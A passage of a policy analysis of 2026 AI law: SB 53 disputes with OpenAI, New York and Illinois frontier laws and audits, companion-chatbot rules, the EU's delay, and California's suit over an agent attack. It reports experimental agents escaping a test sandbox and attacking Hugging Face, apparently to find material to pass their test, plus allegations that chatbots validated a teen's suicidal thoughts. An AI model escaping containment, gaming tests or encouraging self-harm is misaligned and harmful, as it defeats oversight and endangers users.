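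That rating probably sets too high a standard for the statute. SB 53 requires companies to describe and summarise their assessments, but not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. An auditor with no special access to a model could still have checked whether a company had run the tests it promised.

### Did the developers that lagged catch up?

The law should have made the most difference to companies that had done little before. A large developer that released a frontier model in 2026 without a model card or equivalent report, as xAI had done with Grok 4, would be breaking the law. This answers the criticism that only conscientious companies disclose anything.

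There is less reason to expect better frameworks, because SB 53 sets no minimum quality. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in xAI's framework could remain. The law may not apply to some of the other companies they studied. In May 2026, Epoch AI knew of only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold, so at most three developers were known to have released one. Others could be training one, but a company such as Cohere, whose framework scored lowest, may well have no duties under SB 53.

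There is some evidence that legal rules changed what OpenAI wrote, even though it was not behind other developers in 2023. According to the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, which its Preparedness Framework does not assess. The new framework has the same four categories as the European code, so OpenAI probably wrote it with both EU and California rules in mind. The categories may owe more to the experts who drafted the code than to SB 53. OpenAI later faced a complaint about whether it had followed the framework.

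### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

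OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

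Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored the law, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release instead of explaining itself in the safety report that came with the model.

OpenAI's reading may be right, since companies sometimes draft rules badly. But the dispute shows why it matters who writes the rules. OpenAI wrote this one, interpreted an unclear phrase in its own favour, and designed the tests that showed the condition had not been met. Under SB 53 a court could reject that interpretation, but only if the attorney general sued. His office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

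The second complaint, in September, depended less on interpretation. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini found no risk tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. When a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework. If the developer has committed in that framework to assigning a tier for loss of control and its report contains none, it has either skipped the assessment or left out the result.

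OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed Astra for some dangers, and its *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model Critical, the company's highest level, for cybersecurity. It is less clear whether an assessment under one framework can satisfy a promise made in another, especially for a danger that the first framework doesn't cover.

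The maximum fine would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category in each release counted separately, making 12 violations. A $12 million fine would be 0.06% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

Both complaints come from the Midas Project, a critic of OpenAI, and neither proves a breach. They show that publication can make some checking possible, because the group needed only to compare OpenAI's promises with its reports. This method can't reveal whether a company ran a test badly or left an inconvenient result out of both documents. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the law set a low "floor" because companies choose their own rules and can change them, and that this made failing to meet it especially embarrassing.

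Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face also exposed how few events count as a critical safety incident. The law covers four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
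- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but the attack is not known to have injured anyone. According to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. A lawyer might still have argued that it fit the fourth category, since the agents escaped during a test of hacking rather than deception. But the lawyer would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

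California chose this high bar for reporting. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts of SB 53 required companies to report more, and they warned in October 2025 that having less information could make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. The European code sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't make reporting depend on an injury.

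OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to frontier models still in training or testing. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches what OpenAI's own agents had done. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

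During 2026, the public could not tell how many incidents developers had reported under SB 53. The act exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first annual summary until 2027. That summary will include only anonymized and aggregated information.

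## Outside audits: New York, Illinois and California's auditor laws

SB 53 gave California no routine way to check what developers report about themselves, and New York settled for a similar law in March 2026. In July, Illinois became the first state to require such a check when it ordered large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. California passed two laws in September on who may audit AI, but neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

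The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' frontier laws very similar in scope and substance, with Illinois's audit requirement as the prominent exception. The audit is therefore the state duty most likely to have gone beyond company practice. It goes further than most developers had gone, but the auditor will mostly check whether each company follows rules that the company itself wrote.

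### How New York's ban disappeared

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It was narrower than SB 53 in one respect, since it counted a harm only if the harm was a probable consequence of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a substantial factor in it. An early version required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law.

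Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, as Davis Polk explains. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one close to SB 53. The table's account of the June bill comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

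| | New York bill, June 2025 | New York law, as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Which developers count as large | Those spending at least $100 million on computing power | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same as New York's final law |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
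| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

Hochul had a point about specificity, since a company would have had to guess which risks a court would find unreasonable. But the legislature could have defined unreasonable risk or told an agency to define it. The final law leaves each developer to define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so New York law still doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable. This is good evidence for the ratification view, because the rewrite removed the duty that went furthest beyond company practice and kept the written framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats California's finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice.

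New York's law stayed stricter than SB 53 mostly in its reporting deadline and fines. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. But the law defines such incidents in almost the same way as California's does, so a break-in that injured nobody could still go unreported. The fine for repeat violations is three times California's maximum but a tenth of what the legislature first approved.

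According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording differs slightly, though, because a developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each required topic, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. A court might be less willing to accept a vague paragraph under New York's wording, but a detailed description of a weak safeguard would still satisfy it.

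### New York's supervising office

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, calls other parts of the law a "marked departure" from California's. The biggest difference is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and the people officials can contact, and the developer must renew it every two years. The requirement is a little like a licence, but the developer doesn't have to show that its models are safe. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

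The office can also write rules to carry out the act. It may consider requiring developers to report more, for example about what happened after an incident, or to send the office their frameworks. A developer can report on internal risks less often than every three months only if the office agrees to the schedule.

New York's office can add disclosure duties without waiting for the legislature, while California's Department of Technology can only advise. The temporary-phase view predicts that states will gain such powers as they learn. But the office probably couldn't use them to limit how dangerous a model may be. The additional duties the act mentions all concern information, and a developer could argue that the legislature deliberately removed the ban on unsafe releases.

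### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe its audit requirement as a significant step beyond New York's and California's laws. Most of the rest of SB 315 follows those laws, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and New York's 72-hour deadline and maximum fines. Large developers must register from 1 January 2027, but they do not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit until 2028.

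Under section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may limit note-taking and forbid copying. The act does not expressly give the auditor access to the model itself or a right to run new tests on it.

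The auditor then writes a signed report that covers:

- whether the developer substantially complied with section 10
- any material departures from it, with the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance
- the methods and information used, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

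The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Under SB 1047, by contrast, California's attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report.

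Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state law, but only if the state's agency has designated that standard and it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York allows federal substitutes only for incident reporting and sets no audit condition.

### Whether the auditor can judge the framework

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. Illinois has no comparable rules for how safe a frontier model must be. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these cover how to conduct an audit, not which models are too dangerous to release.

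Section 10 largely repeats SB 53's duties on frameworks, reports and misleading statements. So the auditor checks the developer against both the state's rules, which require certain documents and specify what they must cover, and the developer's own framework, which contains the thresholds, tests and safeguards.

Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can break into a well-defended network without help. In testing, the model succeeds after one small hint from a human. The developer records the result accurately, finds that the model is below the framework's threshold and releases it. An auditor could conclude that the developer substantially complied, even if most security experts would have set the threshold lower. The act does not stop the auditor from criticising the threshold, but the recommendations the act requires are about compliance.

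As in California, the developer can also rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The auditor could check that the developer had published both, but could not reject the new version.

Internal controls are a partial exception. An auditor must assess them in detail, and could report that the person responsible for safety had no power to delay a release, even if the developer never promised such a power in its framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects auditors to look for clear lines of responsibility and suggests that developers document how staff report serious problems to their superiors. Outside auditors therefore have some influence over how a company makes decisions, though not over the limits it sets.

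Cooley (2026) expects the audits to go further, with developers having to substantiate their judgements about catastrophic risk and show that their safeguards work. Auditors may come to demand this, especially if a framework promises effective safeguards, but the statute doesn't require them to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. Both firms also describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, while the text limits it to section 10. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor doesn't have to check directly whether a developer reported every incident on time.

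Even an audit this narrow could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have looked for evidence that the company already held its narrow interpretation of the framework before the release.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) caps the fine for skipping the audit at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A very large developer could easily afford this, though it would have to explain its refusal publicly. Section 10 does not require developers to follow the auditor's recommendations. The audit's strongest legal effect is probably that the attorney general can sue if the report reveals a breach of the framework.

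### California's auditors without an audit duty

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". The agency designates these bodies as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the methods for assessing them. It must convene working groups to help identify standards, and each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature.

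Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers can choose whether to use verification organisations, which must show that they have the right expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess.

Earlier versions of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), were quite different from the final law. One would have let private bodies certify AI models under the attorney general's supervision. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win. The legislature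 dropped the presumption, so the final law is not simply the version that suited companies best.

Another version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to the California State Assembly, the commission would have written minimum standards for checking that AI systems met California law, and advanced standards for systems that went substantially further. The state, rather than companies, would then have decided more of the detail. The enacted law instead has working groups, whose standards don't bind developers, though they may eventually be useful to a legislature that wants to make them binding.

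AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) examined a version whose minimum standards applied to audits carried out under state statutes. SB 53 requires no audits, so it would not have brought any under those standards. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which also summarises a version from before enactment, lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of information, and a system for reporting auditors' misconduct.

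OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the California bills. Their support shows that large developers could accept outside verification in principle, but it committed them to little, because the bills did not require them to buy any. The opposition that CSIS describes in New York was to a compulsory evaluation. Amodei had gone further than the bills in June, when he called for mandatory testing.

The California laws could still improve auditing in Illinois. Latham & Watkins warns that few auditors will qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits. A California designation could help an auditor demonstrate its competence in Illinois. CalMatters reports that Newsom has also brought forward the start of the auditor laws.

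### How this differs from the testing companies already bought

Leading developers had used outside testers for years before Illinois acted. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, and CSIS reports that the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Unlike most of this earlier work, which focused on models, the Illinois audits will cover the companies themselves.

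| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who chooses them | Can a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing and reviews, such as METR's | Models, incidents or company data, as agreed | The developer | Yes |
| Federal testing before release | Models' abilities and their effect on national security | The federal agency does the testing | Yes |
| European code of practice | Models | The developer | Only under the code's exceptions, if it has signed |
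| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Compliance with section 10 and internal controls | The developer | No |
| California verification | AI systems and models | The developer, if it wants a state-designated body | Yes |

A model test might reveal a dangerous ability that a company's framework doesn't mention, while a compliance audit of the same company might reveal that it skipped a test it had promised to run. The European code requires outside model tests, while Illinois requires outside compliance audits. No American state yet requires an outside test of a frontier model.

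The closest precedent for Illinois's audit is Anthropic's policy of October 2024, which promised a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its main procedures. Illinois requires a similar review of every large developer and makes each one publish the result. The audit therefore fits the ratification view better than it first appears, since one company had already offered something like it. But California legislators had put compulsory audits in SB 1047 before Anthropic made its promise, and most developers had promised nothing comparable. Illinois enacted its requirement after California and New York had both dropped theirs.

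### Auditors who need their clients

Under Illinois's law, developers choose their own auditors, so an auditor that embarrasses a client may not be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, according to CalMatters. This pressure could be strong in such a small market. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients would lose a third of its income from them if one left, assuming they paid similar fees. The shortage of qualified auditors would give it some protection, because the developer might struggle to replace it.

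Auditors also depend on developers for access to AI models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for running AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but a small organisation might be unable to afford such an investigation without the company's help. The model METR used also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and if the two shared a flaw, METR's model might overlook evidence.

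Illinois's ban on financial interests covers the clearest conflicts, such as an auditor owning shares in its client, but it is less clear whether it covers free credits. The ban allows ordinary fees, and the act doesn't require a developer to change auditors after a few years or to explain why it dropped one. Publishing the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest should help outsiders spot a weak audit, if the redactions leave enough detail.

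California's two laws add some protection, since a state agency will set requirements for independence. But a designated auditor can meet all of them and still worry about losing a client. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Newsom proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Anthropic welcomed the panel's report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. Assigning auditors would address the worry about losing clients most directly, because a developer could no longer replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. But the auditor would still have no standard for deciding whether the developer's own limits were too high.

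## The present-harm side: companion chatbots and the delay of Europe's high-risk rules

If the division of labour between developers and states was temporary, the states' role in regulating present harms should also have changed by late 2026. Developers might have begun writing safeguards against these harms, or states might have shifted their attention from them to frontier AI. This section tests the first possibility against the rules for companion chatbots, and the second against the European Union's postponed rules on high-risk AI.

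### Deaths, lawsuits and the companies' first measures

California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some apps, such as Character.AI, offer characters for friendship or romance, but *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) points out that general assistants such as ChatGPT can be companions too. It cites a finding that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 11% of them daily.

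The earliest death on the committee's list is that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. The judge rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected it and let the case proceed under product liability law, but the two sides settled. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group.

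The companies and California then responded in this order:

- August and September 2025: Raine's parents sue OpenAI. The company announces that parents will be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', switch off features such as memory, and receive alerts when the system detects acute distress.
- October 2025: Newsom signs SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, and vetoes a stricter bill, AB 1064. Meta announces parental controls that include daily time limits, and Character.AI announces a ban on users under 18.
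- August 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens. It applies automatically if users give their age as 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.
- September 2026: Newsom signs SB 1119, known as Adam's Law.

So developers did write safeguards against present harms, but mostly after families had sued and while legislators were already working on bills. The effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from that of the bills. For catastrophic risk, the companies published their frameworks before any catastrophe had happened.

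Character.AI's ban is stricter than anything California has enacted. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversation, but Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could unintentionally keep minors off chatbots altogether.

### From SB 243 to a bill that OpenAI supported

SB 243 requires operators, the companies that offer companion chatbots, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A comparison of versions on LegiPlex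 suggests that an earlier draft required reminders only "periodically", so the legislators probably chose the three-hour interval themselves.

TechNet, a trade association, told the committee that early versions of SB 243 had required outside audits and that legislators removed the requirement after hearing industry's objections. The legislature also removed audits from SB 53 in the same session. On audits, at least, companies were about as successful against a rule on present harm as against one on catastrophic risk.

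Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored AB 1064 and responded to its veto by proposing a ballot measure. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a rival measure that mirrored the state's own rule, SB 243, according to CalMatters (2026). Critics saw OpenAI's proposal as a way to block stronger protections.

The two merged their measures in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the joint text, which would have required age estimation and independent audits, banned advertising targeted at children, and stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them. The joint text left out Common Sense Media's earlier proposal to keep minors off chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

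EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They objected that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, but according to the committee's analysis, SB 1119 built on the measure's framework. The law therefore has mixed authorship, and OpenAI contributed to it more directly than it had to SB 53.

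### What Adam's Law requires

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the legislators behind it, called his death "not an edge case" but "a warning" in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. The table is based on the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Duty | What the state fixed | What the operator still decides |
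|---|---|---|
| Age | Determine users' ages by methods set in state law, or give everyone the protections for children | Which of the two to do |
| Risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | The harms to consider: physical or financial, severe psychological, invasion of privacy, and discrimination | The tests, and which reasonable measures to take |
| Crisis protocol | Refer children to a crisis service. If a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, notify a parent or connect the child directly to a helpline | Whether a threat is credible and imminent |
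| Default settings | One hour of continuous use and two hours a day, no push notifications, and no memory of earlier conversations, with exceptions from age 16 | Very little: only a parent can change the settings |
| Chatbot's conduct | 14 kinds of behaviour to prevent, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and discouraging breaks | Which measures are reasonable |
| Independent audit | A first audit by 2029 for existing chatbots, then one every two years | The auditor, who must be competent and independent |

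Much of this still leaves operators room for judgement. They design their own tests for psychological harm, as frontier developers do for dangerous abilities. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. But while a developer can change its capability thresholds under SB 53 by rewriting its policy, an operator can't change the list of 14 behaviours or the time limits that way.

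The audits differ from Illinois's for the same reason. An auditor can compare a chatbot's default settings with a number in the statute, so the result depends less on what the operator chose to promise. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can request the report itself for cause, though the operator may make redactions. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

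Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 200 children could cost $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and one that affected 100,000 could cost $500 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting on their behalf, can also sue for breaches of the main protections, whereas SB 53 gives members of the public no right to sue.

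According to the National Law Review, Adam's Law removes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its own duties begin six months later. During those six months, the text apparently would not require operators to give children the three-hour reminders or to obey the new time limits. SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force.

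### Why one hour and two hours

The chatbot must end a 15-year-old's session after an hour, and after a second hour that day it must stop until the next day. If no parent has linked an account, these limits can't be changed. The daily limit covers all the chatbots one operator controls, so switching between a company's characters does not reset it. Each operator has a separate limit, however, so a child who used three operators' chatbots could still spend six hours a day with them.

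TechNet objected that such numerical limits replace the operator's own risk assessment, which the bill relies on elsewhere to fit protections to each product. It gave the example of a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school work, for whom the limits might make little sense. The objection has some force, because the committee's analysis describes harms from emotional reliance and long conversations but cites no study that supports one hour as the threshold between safe and harmful use.

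A legislature can still defend a rough limit because parents can change it, it is easy to check, and it gives some protection to children whose parents have never opened the settings. Meta had already introduced daily limits as a parental control. California's main addition was to set the numbers and make the limits the default for every operator that admits children.

Legislators softened other parts of the bill over the summer. The July committee version required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, allowed punitive damages, and gave operators 12 hours to notify a parent of a substantial risk. The final version requires audits every two years and does not expressly allow punitive damages. Operators must notify a parent "as soon as practicable", in narrower circumstances, or can provide a direct link to a helpline instead. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin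 Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that late amendments also narrowed families' ability to sue. Politico reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom the week before the bill passed, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. It is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments.

The time limits survived all this. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it strongly supported the bill and listed the requirements it favoured, including age checks, independent audits and parental tools. Its letter mentions its own quiet hours and break reminders but not the one-hour or two-hour limits. O’Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, does not mention the limits either, and suggests that further study during implementation could improve key provisions. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore poor evidence that the limits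 only wrote its existing practice into law.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Other states turned to existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The states alleged that ChatGPT encourages self-harm, reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They said OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws by misleading users about safety, and had created a public nuisance, but no court had yet established any of these claims.

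The states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, especially with young users. They also seek penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* quotes Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, as saying the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, drawing on the Associated Press, says the allegations may concern events before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August. The states answer that new safeguards do not prove the chatbot is now safe enough, and Common Sense Media has questioned whether the protections work as intended. The launch date matters for what a court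 should order OpenAI to do now, but is a weaker defence against claims about what the company told users earlier.

The suits also go beyond present harms. The states want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint refers to a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A court seems unlikely to grant the states' request, but if one did, a present-harm case would limit frontier development more strictly than any American statute does. The request also shows that the attorneys general no longer treat present harms and catastrophic risk as separate subjects.

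### What Europe postponed

The European Union had gone further than California on automated decisions, at least on paper. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk in areas such as hiring, credit, education, access to public benefits and policing. A second high-risk group covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applications must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data and examine that data for bias. It must also keep technical documentation, make the system log its operation, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and design the software so that a person can oversee it and override its results. Before selling the software, the company must check that it meets these requirements, and for hiring software it can normally do this without an outside body. Employers must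 follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants about the system's use. A bank that uses AI to judge whether people are creditworthy must also assess the effect on their fundamental rights.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. The Commission gained its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned.

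The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. It argued that the technical standards were late, that some member states had not yet named the responsible authorities, and that companies would face unnecessary costs if they had to comply before they knew what the rules required. More than 100 civil-society groups opposed the wider package, which also changed data-protection rules, as a historic retreat on digital rights. Critics of the delay said people would continue to face automated decisions without the promised protections. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 could therefore escape duties that would have applied under the old timetable.

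The missing standards are a real problem, especially for small companies, but they do not fully explain why the Union treated the two halves of the Act differently. The general-purpose rules had no finished standards either. The Commission temporarily filled that gap with a code of practice, but asked for more time for the high-risk rules. A code is admittedly easier to write for a few dozen model developers than for thousands of companies selling tools to employers, banks and schools.

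Job applicants still had some protection during the delay, since European law already prohibited discrimination in hiring and restricted some fully automated decisions. The legislature kept the high-risk duties and changed only their dates, so rule-making did not pass to the developers, even though Europe's enforcement priorities moved towards frontier AI.

The two sides have partly converged on chatbots. Developers now write detailed rules for how their models should treat teenagers, and OpenAI helped shape the framework behind Adam's Law. But California made the final choices on several important points, and the second law is stricter than the first. The temporary-phase view predicts roughly this process for catastrophic risk, but with chatbots it took about a year.

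Observed harm probably helped, since legislators could point to particular children and to conversations that lasted months, but it isn't enough by itself to produce an exact limit. Discrimination in hiring is also a present harm, yet the AI Act does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates is unacceptable. The Omnibus added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so the same legislature could act quickly on a harm that was easier to define.

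Time limits were also easier to measure and correct. Anyone can count minutes, and if the number is wrong, a parent can change it the same day. Regulators have no comparably simple measure of how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, and a limit set too high could be much harder to correct after an attack. The contrast with developers' capability thresholds is therefore partly due to the difficulty of measuring danger and partly due to who has more influence over the law.

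## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

The states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's treatment of young users relied on laws much older than chatbots. California took the same approach to frontier development on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over a cyberattack its AI agents had carried out in July. Although the state already had SB 53, Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance.

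One part of his case would hold OpenAI to its own safety promises. The other would have a judge decide whether the company's safeguards were good enough, a judgment that none of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois requires anyone to make.

### The attack in July

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in a sandbox, a test environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of agents got out, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

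The known damage was small. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for material to help them pass the test. The investigators found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests. It was more worrying that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

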